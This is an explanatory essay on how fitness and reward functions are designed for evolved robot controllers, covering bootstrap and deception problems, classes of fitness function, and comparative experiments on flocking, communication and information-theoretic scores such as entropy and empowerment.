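# Principled and Ad Hoc Fitness and Reward Design for Evolved Controllers

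## What a fitness function does and what makes one principled or ad hoc

Evolutionary robotics uses artificial evolution to find robot controllers, and sometimes robot bodies. A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The designer writes a fitness function rather than the controller itself. This function scores each candidate controller on what its robot did, and an algorithm keeps and varies the candidates with the best scores. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) surveyed the field's work on real robots and found that the fitness function often limits how good the controllers become. Scores level off once the function no longer separates the better candidates from the worse.

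### One evolutionary run

Light-seeking, or phototaxis, is a standard task in the field, where a robot has to find a lamp and drive up to it. A small robot for this task might have two wheels, each with its own motor, and a light sensor on either side of its front. Its controller can be a neural network described by only six numbers. Each motor's speed is a weighted sum of the two sensor readings plus a constant, so each motor needs three numbers. Those six numbers form the genome, the string of values that evolution alters.

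The run begins with, say, 100 genomes of random numbers. Most of the resulting robots spin on the spot, back into a wall or stand still. *Evolutionary robotics: what, why, and where to* (Doncieux et al., 2015) describes the four steps used to score each robot. The algorithm translates the genome into a working controller, puts the robot in its environment, lets it act there for a period called an episode, and computes a fitness value from its behaviour. Suppose an episode lasts 60 seconds and the score is the robot's closeness to the lamp at the end. A robot whose left wheel speeds up when the right sensor brightens will curve clumsily towards the lamp and score higher than those that spin on the spot.

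The algorithm then selects the best 20 genomes and fills the next generation with altered copies of them. Mutation adds small random amounts to some of a genome's numbers, and crossover splices the genomes of two parents. Each of the hundred new genomes is run for an episode and scored, and the cycle repeats until a controller is good enough or the allotted computing time runs out. The designer also shapes the outcome by choosing the sensors, the arena and the starting positions, but the score determines which robots leave descendants.

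This procedure is a genetic algorithm. An evolution strategy keeps a single vector of weights, $\theta$, at the centre of its search. It makes $n$ perturbed copies by adding Gaussian noise, $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, scores each copy, and moves the centre towards the perturbations that scored well. In a simple form the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\epsilon_i ,$$

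where $s_i$ is the score of copy $i$, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $\alpha$ the size of the step. Both methods need a number for each controller and nothing else about why it did well.

### How evolution differs from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains the same kind of controller, called a "policy", from a reward at every time step. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, shows the contrast in a few lines of code, where the program adds up the rewards during an episode and gives the evolutionary algorithm only the total. Standard evolution therefore keeps the weights fixed during an episode and changes them between episodes. A reinforcement learner can also change them during an episode, as *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) does with simulated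 robots made of soft blocks.

Adding up rewards discards information about when they were earned. Let $d_t$ be the lamp robot's distance from the lamp after $t$ seconds, and let the reward for each second be the distance it gained, $d_{t-1} - d_t$. A reinforcement learner receives 60 rewards in order, so it can link a jump in reward at second 12 to the turn just before it. An evolutionary algorithm receives only the sum, in which the intermediate distances cancel and leave $d_0 - d_{60}$, the starting distance minus the final one. Evolution therefore gets the same signal whether the robot is rewarded every second or once for the same net progress, though these are very different signals for a reinforcement learner.

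*Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, a later chapter of the textbook, reports that reinforcement learning often needs fewer trials than evolution when the environment gives a reward at every step. *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to gradient-based methods extracting more information from each step. Evolution, however, needs no derivatives and can work with a score available only at the end of an episode, such as whether a robot arm picked up the object.

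A controller's total from a single episode can also be misleading because it may reflect luck. The textbook's example is a simulated two-legged walker on randomly generated terrain, which must average above 300 points over 100 trials to count as successful. When fitness was the total from one episode, a weak controller could reach the next generation because it happened to get easy terrain, and the best evolved walker averaged only about 220 to 230. When fitness was the mean of 16 episodes, which took 16 times as much computation, the evolved walker passed 300.

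### The task measure, the score and the controller

The task measure is the result the designer cares about, and it can differ from the score used to guide the search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates the difference with a robot arm that has to lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The training reward is the sum of three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. The task measure is the share of test episodes that end in a successful hold. An arm that hovers beside the cube earns reward for reaching it but scores zero on the task measure.

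A controller's behavior is also distinct from its score on the task measure. Two controllers can both hold the cube in eight episodes out of ten while one moves smoothly and the other jerks all the way up. If the designer minds the jerking, the task measure is missing a criterion, and improving the search will not add it.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the relation between these things into an optimisation problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes it as

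$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right].$$

| Symbol | Meaning | For the lamp robot |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | A candidate reward or fitness function | Final closeness to the lamp |
| $\mathcal{R}$ | The set of candidates under consideration | Every weighted sum of closeness and time spent facing the lamp |
| $M$ | The training environment | The simulated arena |
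| $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ | The controller that the learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ delivers in $M$ under $R$ | The winner of a whole evolutionary run |
| $F$ | The task measure | The share of fresh trials in which the robot reaches the lamp |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over chance | The mean over many runs with different random numbers |
| $R^*$ | A best candidate | The weighting whose winners reach the lamp most often |

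The formula reads from the inside out. The designer chooses a score, evolves a controller under it, tests that controller on the task, repeats the process to average out luck, and prefers the score whose controllers do best. Evaluating a candidate $R$ therefore takes at least one complete run of evolution. Singh and colleagues call $F$ the "fitness", but in evolutionary robotics the fitness function is the one selection uses, which here is $R$.

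The formula does not require $R^*$ to resemble $F$, and in experiments by Singh and colleagues it did not. Their simulated agent lived for 75,000 time steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The task measure rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not raise it directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The agent learned by reinforcement during its life, and the researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each with a different set of values for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Under the best of them, the agent received −0.05 when hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst that was not part of the task measure. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalized thirst. Functions that rewarded the absence of thirst too strongly led the agent to drink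 enough but eat too little.

This learner was not an evolutionary one, so its lesson for evolved controllers is about the structure of the problem. A score serves two purposes, which *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, following the researcher Jonathan Sorg, describes as defining the task and laying the bread crumbs that help an agent learn it. The thirst penalty serves only the second purpose.

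### The bootstrap problem and deception

The task measure can be a poor fitness score when random controllers rarely succeed. For the lamp robot, it would give one point for arriving and none otherwise. If the arena has walls and a random controller has one chance in 10,000 of reaching the lamp, a first generation of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing a single success. In the other 99% of cases every robot scores zero, so there is no basis for selecting one over another. This is the bootstrap problem. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) describes how the population then drifts without direction through an uninteresting part of the search space.

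Rewarding closeness to the lamp solves this problem, because some random robot always ends up nearer than the rest. But it can create another. Suppose a wall stands 20 centimetres in front of the lamp, and its open end is 1.5 metres from the lamp. A robot that drives straight at the light stops at the wall. A robot that has half of the right behaviour and starts to go around the wall is 1.5 metres from the lamp when its time runs out. Selection keeps the robot at the wall and discards the one with the partly correct behaviour.

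A score that rises along a path leading away from the solution is deceptive. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) quotes Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who define a deceptive objective as one that misleads search by "actively pointing the wrong way". Such an objective breaks the condition, given by Doncieux and colleagues, that the score must increase on average all the way from the random first controllers to the desired one. According to Gomes and colleagues, more variety among the genomes may not help, because the fault can lie in the fitness function itself.

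The bootstrap problem is a flat score, deception is a score that leads the search away from the goal, and a designer who fixes one may introduce the other. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* finds the same tension in reinforcement learning, between rewards that are easy to optimise but stray from the designer's intent and rewards that match it but come too rarely to learn from.

The usual solution is shaping, which means adding terms so that partial progress earns credit. In the literature, "fitness shaping" has two unrelated meanings. Gomes and colleagues use it for this kind of help, which breaks a task into easier sub-goals and requires prior knowledge of the task. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) uses it for replacing raw scores with values that depend only on their rank, so that a robot that wins narrowly counts the same as one that wins by a wide margin. *Bridging Spherical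 Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) still uses the term in that sense. Ranking requires no knowledge of the task, and it cannot solve deception, because the robot at the wall still ranks above the robot on its way around. Below, "shaping" always means added terms.

### Principled and ad hoc as kinds of justification

Whether a design choice in a fitness function is principled or ad hoc depends on the reason for it, not on the formula alone. A choice is principled if its reason can be stated before the trials, such as a derivation from the task, a theorem, or a general principle. It is ad hoc if its only justification is that it worked in those trials.

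Two designers can choose the same fitness function, final closeness to the lamp, for different reasons. The first has an open arena and argues that each metre closer to the lamp leaves one metre less to drive, so the score orders controllers by how much of the task remains. The second tries final closeness, time spent facing the lamp and total light received, and keeps final closeness because the robots evolved with it reached the lamp. Both may evolve the same robots, but the difference matters when someone adds a wall. The first designer's argument assumed a clear straight path to the lamp, so that designer can see that the wall breaks the assumption. The second has only the results of three trials in an open arena, which don't show that a wall would matter.

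A principled fitness function can still be wrong, since its derivation may start from a false assumption about the robot, and an ad hoc one found by trial and error can produce excellent controllers. A theorem that a designer finds after the trials still counts as a principled justification because it does not depend on their outcome, unlike an explanation made up to fit the results.

A single fitness function can also have both principled and ad hoc parts. In the hunger experiment, anyone who knew that thirst prevents eating could have argued in advance for some penalty on thirst. But the only justification for setting it to 0.04 is that this value performed best in a search through thousands of candidates.

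Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, divide the pressures that researchers add to a search into goal refiners, which change what counts as a good solution, and process helpers, which assist the search. Doncieux (2014), a set of lecture slides, defines process helpers more strictly, requiring that they leave the best solution unchanged. A designer who applies either label is making a claim that may or may not be defensible. A bonus for facing the lamp might qualify as a process helper in an open arena. Among walls, however, a robot that turns away to make a detour loses points, and the bonus may become an unintended goal refiner.

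Most fitness functions in the field have had the weaker kind of support. Nelson and colleagues found that the largest group by far was hand-made functions fitted to a particular task, which designers developed by trial and error, guided by their own expertise. Doncieux and colleagues judged in 2015 that the choice of fitness functions was still "to a large extent ad hoc". Neither source counts the trials behind each function. Such a count would be hard to get from published work, which seldom reports the functions that designers tried and rejected. Nelson and colleagues point out that most attempts that produced no working controller were probably never published.

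## Deciding how much of the solution to write into the score

A designer usually has some idea of how a robot could do its task, and has to decide how much of that idea to put into the fitness function. For a robot that collects pucks, the function might award points only for each puck in the nest, or it might also award points for driving forwards, turning away from walls and closing the gripper at the right moment. Nelson and colleagues sorted the functions in their survey by how much of this prior knowledge they contain. Evolution has to find more of the solution itself when the function contains less of this knowledge.

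### Seven classes of fitness function

The table lists their seven classes and shows how each might score a puck collector that has a gripper and a nest in one corner of its arena.

| Class | Designer's knowledge | A score for the puck collector |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | How closely its motor commands match those of a human driver who had the same sensor readings |
| Behavioural | High | Points for turning when a front sensor fires and for closing the gripper on anything between its jaws |
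| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | Points for approaching pucks, later for gripping them, and finally for delivering them |
| Tailored | Moderate | Pucks delivered, plus time spent facing the nest while carrying one |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Pucks delivered, in an arena where the pucks lie further away as evolution goes on |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Pucks delivered while another evolving robot goes after the same ones |
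| Aggregate | Very low | Pucks in the nest at the end |

The scheme separates behavioural terms, which score how the robot acts, from aggregate terms, which score only what it achieved. Tailored functions usually mix the two. Nelson and colleagues also call a function tailored when it gives partial credit in a way that assumes something about the solution. Rewarding closeness to a lamp, for example, assumes that nearer is always better.

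The survey's tables list 53 experiments, of which 24 used tailored functions, 10 behavioural, 10 aggregate, and 9 incremental or competitive ones. In nine of the ten aggregate experiments the robot had to walk, drive or fly, and in the tenth it had to push an object. The bootstrap problem probably explains this. Most random controllers move a robot at least a little, so distance travelled distinguishes between controllers in the first generation, whereas a count of delivered pucks would not.

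The class of a fitness function also depends on how the designer defines the task. Distance travelled is an aggregate term if the task is to walk as far as possible, but if the task is to reach a lamp, it rewards movement that may not help.

### Fitness space

The amount of prior knowledge is only one way in which fitness functions can differ. Floreano and Urzelai describe a "fitness space" with three axes in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*. Dario Floreano also set out this scheme in a book with Stefano Nolfi.

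One axis for classifying scores runs from functional to behavioural. A functional score measures the causes of behaviour inside the controller. For example, an early experiment on a walking robot rewarded neural oscillations with the right frequency and amplitude. A behavioural score measures effects, such as the distance the robot walked. If a worn wheel makes a robot veer, a behavioural score falls but a purely functional score does not change. Behavioural scores in this sense are close to what Nelson and colleagues call aggregate, and from here on "behavioural" has their meaning instead.

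Fitness functions also range from explicit to implicit, and the more explicit ones generally have more terms. Extra terms give the designer more control over the outcome, but the designer has to weight them against each other, and they can make the problem too hard for a random first generation.

The axis from external to internal describes whether a robot can measure the score with its own sensors. A robot can read its own battery and bump sensors, but measuring its exact distance from an obstacle requires an outside observer, such as an overhead camera. A simulator provides both kinds of information, so the difference starts to matter when a designer wants to continue evolution on a real robot without a camera.

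Floreano and Urzelai illustrate the axes with two imaginary scores for a walking robot:

$$f_1 = 2a + bd, \qquad f_2 = c + d.$$

Here $a$ measures how well the legs oscillate at a chosen frequency, $b$ is the distance covered, $c$ is the activity of the motors, and $d$ is high when the robot's belly is off the floor. Floreano and Urzelai expect $f_1$ to produce an efficient gait of the chosen kind, but to need more generations and a device for measuring distance. A robot can compute $f_2$ with its own sensors, but it could score well by dancing on the spot. The scheme can therefore place two functions relative to each other, but they do not offer it as a method for designing one.

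### What each kind of term costs

Behavioural terms ease the bootstrap problem, because some random controllers will happen to turn when a front sensor fires, and selection can begin with those.

The drawback of writing much of the solution into the score is that evolution tends to produce the behavior the designer described. In a 1998 experiment by Nick Jakobi, a simulated eight-legged robot earned points for walking forwards when nothing was near, for turning when a side sensor detected an obstacle, and for backing away when its bumper touched something. The controllers worked on the real robot, but Nelson and colleagues concluded that evolution had found nothing new and that Jakobi had in effect "programmed in a roundabout way" a solution he already knew.

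Such detail is not always necessary. For another legged robot, Gomi and Ide multiplied together terms for leg cycles, motor overload, body tilt and scraping the belly on the floor, but other researchers evolved comparable gaits with aggregate functions. The survey also found little connection between the amount of knowledge in a score and the complexity of the resulting controller. The most complex controllers, which combined three or four simpler behaviours, came from four experiments. One used a score that favoured a known solution, and three used scores with relatively little prior knowledge. Many experiments on plain obstacle avoidance used more elaborate functions than these.

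A behavioural fitness function can produce behaviour that none of its terms describes. Floreano and Mondada (1996) scored a small wheeled robot on moving fast and avoiding obstacles. They also gave it a simulated battery and put a charging station under a light. No term rewarded charging, but they had built the pressure to recharge into the environment, because a robot with an empty battery could no longer earn points for speed. Robots evolved that returned to the station before their batteries ran out.

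Aggregate terms don't specify how a controller should solve the task, but they risk giving every controller a score of zero. Floreano and Urzelai ran an experiment with a score close to purely aggregate. The robot had to turn on a light by driving over a black patch at one end of a small arena. It then earned a point for each tenth of a second it spent on a grey patch under the light at the other end. A robot that completed only half of this sequence scored zero.

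Evolution nevertheless started for some types of controller. With a conventional network, whose connection weights stayed fixed during the episode, the best robots spent about half of their 50 seconds on the grey patch. With a network that adjusted its own weights as the robot moved, they spent about 60%, and they passed the conventional network's best result in less than half as many generations. A compact network in which all the connections into a neuron had the same fixed strength never scored. Floreano and Urzelai attribute this to the network's design. The score alone could not have shown that, because it would be zero whether the search had been unlucky or the controller was incapable of the task.

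Nelson and colleagues suggest starting with a tailored fitness function and, once the robots succeed occasionally, switching to an aggregate one with competition between the robots.

### Comparisons on the same task

Most experiments in the survey differ in robot, task and algorithm as well as in fitness function, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of prior knowledge. A few researchers have varied only the fitness function.

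Hamann and Divband Soorati (2015), in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested four of the seven classes in simulation. They used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves a neural network's wiring and weights, on tasks that included avoiding obstacles and returning periodically to a goal. They measured how fast each class converged and how well the best controllers could adapt, and compared the controllers across classes. They found that more prior knowledge can make a task easier, which supports half of the trade-off. Tasks with well-known solutions are less suited to testing the other half, that less prior knowledge lets evolution find something better.

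Shannon, Nehaniv and Phon-Amnuaisuk (2021), in *Cartpole Problem with PDL and GP Using Multi-objective Fitness Functions*, deliberately chose the cart-pole problem, in which a controller moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright on it. They evolved one population with three objectives, to represent high prior knowledge, and another with two, to represent low. They describe this task as the worst case for the simpler function, because an inventive solution would not improve performance. The experiment was therefore designed to measure the most a designer might lose by writing a simpler score.

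A real-robot comparison gives more detailed numbers. Doitsidis, Tsourveloudis and Piperidis (2009), in *Evolution of Fuzzy Controllers for Robotic Vehicles*, evolved controllers that drove a small robot to a target past fixed obstacles, in an arena of 3.7 by 4.5 metres. Each controller was a set of fuzzy rules, which use words such as "close" and "far left" in place of exact numbers. A human expert wrote the rules, and evolution adjusted only what the words meant. The researchers ran 80 generations under each of three functions:

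- The behavioural function multiplied wheel speed by clearance from obstacles and did not include the target.
- The function they called aggregate scored how close to the target the robot finished.
- The tailored function added clearance to that closeness score.

They then ran the best controller from each on four test routes. Their efficiency measure adds four ratios, for closeness to the target, time taken, clearance and speed. Each ratio compares a controller with the best of the three on that measure, so a controller that was best at everything would score 4.

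| Function | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.82 | 3.77 | 3.68 |
| Tailored | 4.00 | 3.70 | 3.68 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Aggregate | 3.73 | 3.72 | 3.84 | 3.86 | 3.79 |

The behavioural function comes last by about 0.1, but even this small gap is doubtful. *An Empirical Study for Fitness Function Selection in Fuzzy Logic Controllers*, an earlier account of the same tests by Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis, gives the behavioural controller 3.98 on route 4, and the raw measurements in both papers agree with that figure. With it, the behavioural controller scores highest on that route and its mean rises to 3.74. The two papers also print the same raw measurements for routes 2 and 3 but different efficiencies, so at least one set must be a misprint. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the behavioural controller came first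 when Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis left out closeness to the target.

The experiment is also a weak test of prior knowledge. On the first three routes, the controller tuned with the function that ignored the target still finished within 7 centimetres of it, because the expert's rules already used the target's direction. Every controller therefore began with most of the solution. The "aggregate" function gave partial credit for distance, which Nelson and colleagues would class as tailored. All three functions also penalized staying too close to obstacles, using a threshold the researchers found by experiment. The experiment shows that the three functions can tune a working controller about equally well, but it gives little evidence about whether an aggregate function could have produced one from nothing.

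Extra knowledge can also correct a false assumption in a simpler score. If a wall makes distance to the goal deceptive, the score can instead measure the route around the wall. *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* (2018) tested a score based on A*, an algorithm that finds short routes past obstacles, while evolving both the bodies and the controllers of robots. The A* score produced fitter robots than plain distance in most cases, but the results varied too much to be conclusive.

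### Schooling and flocking

Collective motion makes the choice harder, because a designer may know how each animal behaves without knowing how to score the group. Craig Reynolds's boids program produces convincing flocks from three rules. Each simulated bird moves towards the centre of its neighbours, avoids colliding with them and matches their heading. These rules seem usable as terms in a fitness function.

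In 1996 Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried to evolve neural networks that would make simulated fish school in three dimensions, with realistic inertia and drag. They rewarded the fish for behaviour such as matching their neighbours' speed or keeping a certain distance, but the fish learned only to gather or to spread out. The researchers concluded that schooling depends on too many interacting factors for a simple score, and that evolving it might be harder than programming it by hand. *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology*, by Ward, Gobet and Kendall, quotes them as knowing of no "quantitative scalar measure of schooling" in the literature. Zaera, Cliff and Bruten did not publish the functions they tried, so later researchers could not check whether the scores, the physics or the search caused the failure.

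Ward and colleagues left schooling out of the score. Their simulated prey and predators gained energy by eating and lost it by moving and colliding, and those with more energy were more likely to reproduce. Over ten runs of 25 generations, the average distance between prey was 122 units, compared with 152 at their random starting positions. This is weak evidence of schooling, because the food lay in clumps and prey that moved closer to each other also moved closer to food (a correlation of 0.91), so they may have been gathering to eat. Removing the predators did not significantly change the distance between prey. In a further experiment, the researchers made mating a source of energy, which favoured staying close together, and judged by eye that the prey schooled. A designer can therefore encourage schooling without scoring it directly, by choosing how much energy each action gains or loses.

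In *Evolving mobile robots able to display collective behaviour*, Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi used a tailored score to evolve simulated robots to gather and move together towards a light. The score rewarded the group for compactness and for speed towards the light. Flocking appeared in one run out of ten.

In 2019 Ramos, Oliveira and colleagues, in *Evolving flocking in embodied agents*, returned to Reynolds's rules and published their functions in full. They simulated groups of 5 to 16 wheeled robots that could sense each other up to 25 centimetres away. The fitness function was

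$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C_t + S_t + A_t\right) + M,$$

where $C$ rewards cohesion, $S$ subtracts points for collisions, $A$ rewards alignment and $T$ is the number of time steps. The researchers added $M$, a reward for moving up to 5 metres from the start, after early robots flocked around their starting positions and went nowhere. This term was ad hoc in origin, though a designer could have justified it in advance.

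They first scored each robot in relation to its neighbours, as Reynolds's rules suggest. The best controller from 30 runs produced small flocks that drifted apart. Reducing the weight of cohesion or alignment did not help. The reason is visible in the alignment term. If each robot's heading is an arrow of length 1 at angle $\theta$, the length of the average arrow is 1 when all robots face the same way and 0 when their headings cancel out. The two versions of the term are

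$$A_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left\lVert \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{a \in G_k} e^{i\theta_a}\right\rVert, \qquad A_{\text{global}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_k}\right\rVert,$$

where $N$ is the number of robots and $G_k$ is robot $k$ together with its $n_k - 1$ neighbours. Suppose 16 robots split into two groups of eight that drive in opposite directions. Every robot agrees with its neighbours, so the local term gives a perfect 1. The global term gives 0.

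Ramos and colleagues then scored the whole group, using the global alignment term and a cohesion term equal to one divided by the number of separate groups. Finally, they removed the reward for alignment. The table shows averages over 400 fresh trials for the best controller from each set of 30 runs.

| What the function scored | Alignment | Number of groups | Share of robots in the largest group |
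|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot and its neighbours | 0.90 | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| The whole group | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| The whole group, without alignment | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Part of the improvement in the middle row is unsurprising, because the score was built from two of the three test measures. This does not explain the alignment figure in the last row, which is almost as high even though no term rewarded alignment. Robots that have to travel and stay in one group do best if they face the same way. The robots also evolved an opening manoeuvre that no term described, circling for about 30 seconds to find each other before setting off.

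Reynolds's rules worked well as instructions for each bird, but they were a poor measure of whether a group was flocking. The fitness function that worked best left out one of the rules and described the result, a group that stays together, avoids collisions and goes somewhere. It is also more external in terms of fitness space, because it uses the number of groups, which a robot that senses only 25 centimetres around it cannot count.

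Ramos and colleagues present their result as contradicting the claim that a simple explicit score cannot produce such behaviour. It shows that one can, but for robots that move on a flat surface without inertia and each have a sensor that reports their neighbours' average heading. The 1996 fish had a harder problem, and the new result does not explain why they failed.

### Signals that no term rewarded

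Some research questions need an aggregate score to produce a meaningful answer. A study of when robots begin to communicate, for example, cannot reward signalling, because the signals might then appear only because they were rewarded. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) therefore scored pairs of simulated e-pucks, small two-wheeled educational robots, only on the share of each 60-second episode they spent over a patch of food.

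A robot could detect the food only by driving over it. Each robot could switch a one-bit signal on or off, and its partner could sense the signal's direction and strength. Both robots in a pair had the same neural network. The food covered about 3% of a square arena one metre wide, so a robot that wandered at random had a fair chance of crossing it and scoring a little. This probably explains why the bootstrap problem did not stop the search.

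Three independent runs reached almost the same score in different ways:

| Run | Score | Time signalling on the food | Time signalling off the food | Score with the signal's direction scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food signal | 0.588 | 96% | 1% | 0.353 |
| No signal | 0.574 | 0% | 0% | 0.566 |
| Beacon | 0.600 | 83% | almost 100% | 0.203 |

In the food-signal run, a robot signalled when it had found food, and its partner came. In the beacon run, robots signalled nearly all the time, which let each steer by the other's position. Scrambling the signal's direction hurt both strategies, so the robots were using that information. The silent pair searched separately and did about as well as the signalling pairs.

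Montes-Gonzalez then kept the same score but changed the robots' sensors and controllers. In a single run with a compass that gave the food's direction and proximity, the score reached 0.928 and signalling disappeared. In other runs, he added built-in reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles. Even after evolution had adjusted the reflexes' priorities, three runs averaged only 0.362, against 0.587 without reflexes. The avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle, and the reflexes often took control away from the network while it was searching. Evolution weakened the avoidance reflex in all three runs. A designer who keeps prior knowledge out of the score can still introduce it through the sensors or the controller, where it can also help or hinder.

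The three strategies tied only in the small arena. When Montes-Gonzalez moved the same controllers to an arena 1.5 metres wide, with longer episodes, the food-signal pair lost 5% of its score, the beacon pair 23% and the silent pair 36%. He also evolved three new pairs in the large arena, and each strategy appeared once. The food-signal pair scored 0.551, the silent pair 0.387 and the beacon pair 0.229. One run per strategy is too few to tell how often each would evolve, or whether beacons are always worse than silence in a large arena.

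## Replacing task terms with a general principle

Even an aggregate score is specific to one task. Montes-Gonzalez scored his robots on the time they spent over food, so a robot with any other job would need a different score. Some researchers leave the task out of the score and reward something that should benefit any robot in any environment, such as varied experience or control over its surroundings. Doncieux and Mouret call such pressures task-agnostic because they require no knowledge of how to solve the task. A designer can justify them before the first trial, so they are obvious candidates for a principled fitness function.

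### Varied experience

Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, scored a simulated robot on the variety of its own sensor and motor readings. The robot had eight infrared sensors and two motors, so each time step produced a list of ten numbers. A clustering algorithm grouped similar lists into "sensorimotor states" and counted how often the robot was in each one. If state $i$ takes up a share $p_i$ of the episode, the score is the entropy

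$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

measured in bits. Suppose the lamp robot has only four states: open floor, wall on the left, wall on the right and wall ahead.

| Robot | Share of time in each state | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still on open floor | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits |
| Mostly crosses open floor | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 bits |
| Divides its time equally | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 bits |

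The robot can compute this score on board, without an overhead camera or a map. But the score ignores where the robot goes. A robot that twists back and forth in a corner, so that walls appear and disappear around it, can earn nearly the full 2 bits. Delarboulas and colleagues recognised this weakness and gave the example of a robot "dancing in front of a wall".

Their second score, "discovery", rewards such a dance less over time. Each robot inherits its ancestors' states and visit counts, adds its own visits, and receives the entropy of the combined counts as its score. Suppose the ancestors spent 90 steps in state A and 10 in state B, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a descendant spends ten more steps in A, the entropy falls to 0.44. It rises to 0.68 if those ten steps are in B, and to 0.87 if they are in a new state.

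The researchers called the first score "curiosity", but current usage differs. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) reserves that word for rewards based on an internal model's errors, uncertainty or learning, and puts rewards for spreading visits widely in a separate family called entropy.

Delarboulas and colleagues tested both scores in two mazes, with 11 runs per score and 2,000 controllers per run. They compared the scores with novelty search, which here rewarded a robot for finishing far from where others had finished, and with Floreano and Mondada's behavioural function, which rewarded moving fast and avoiding obstacles. The table shows how much of the easier maze the robots visited at least ten times.

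| Score | The 100 best controllers | All controllers in the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Discovery | 8.1% | 45.5% |
| Novelty | 21.0% | 49.2% |

Novelty search produced the better selection of top controllers, while entropy produced the better coverage over the whole search. The first column matters more to a designer who needs one patrol robot. Discovery does badly in that column partly because its top scorers are mostly the last robots of each run, which earned credit for the few corners their ancestors had missed.

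In the harder maze, the best entropy controllers caught up with those from novelty search. That maze has regions that give different sensor readings, whereas the easier one repeats the same pattern of walls. The entropy robots kept to the walls in both mazes, since open floor always gives the same reading, but they visited the far chambers more often than the novelty robots did. The old behavioural function also beat novelty search on coverage by all controllers, so thorough exploration of a maze is not evidence that the designer needed a general principle.

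### Coordination and control

Information theory can also score a group. Sperati, Trianni and Nolfi (2008), in *Evolving coordinated group behaviours through maximisation of mean mutual information*, wanted a replacement for the separate function that designers write for each new coordination problem. They used mutual information, which measures how much one robot's motor state reveals about another's:

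$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the two robots' states taken as a pair. Suppose two robots each drive forwards half the time and turn half the time. If they switch independently, each has an entropy of 1 bit, the pair has 2 bits, and the mutual information is 0. If they always switch together, the pair has only 1 bit and the mutual information is 1. Two robots that drive forwards for the whole episode also score 0, because neither varies. The score therefore requires both variety and coordination.

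In two experiments, each with three robots, coordinated behaviour evolved with an estimate of this quantity as the only criterion. The formula does not specify which behaviour the robots coordinate, so a group that turns left and right in unison on the spot could score as well as one that explores together.

Empowerment applies the same measure to a single robot's actions and its later sensor readings. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, objected that designers had to invent and tweak utility functions case by case, and proposed

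$$E = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n}).$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the sequences can produce. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or step in four directions can reach five positions in one step, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits. In five steps it can reach 61 positions, which gives 5.93 bits.

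*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the mutual information into the entropy of the next state minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. This distinguishes empowerment from mere variety. A robot facing a randomly flickering lamp has varied readings but gains no empowerment from them, because its actions don't affect the flicker. Empowerment depends on the robot's state, environment and available actions, not on its controller, so a controller can raise it only by taking the robot to places where it has more options.

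Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment around a box on the grid, with and without a sensor for the box's position.

| | Fixed box | Box the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lowest near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, highest near the box |
| Sensor does not report the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lowest near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |

The same formula makes a fixed box an obstacle and a movable box an attraction, though it has no term for boxes. The movable box is an attraction only if the designer includes it in the sensor reading. Otherwise, pushing it does not raise the score.

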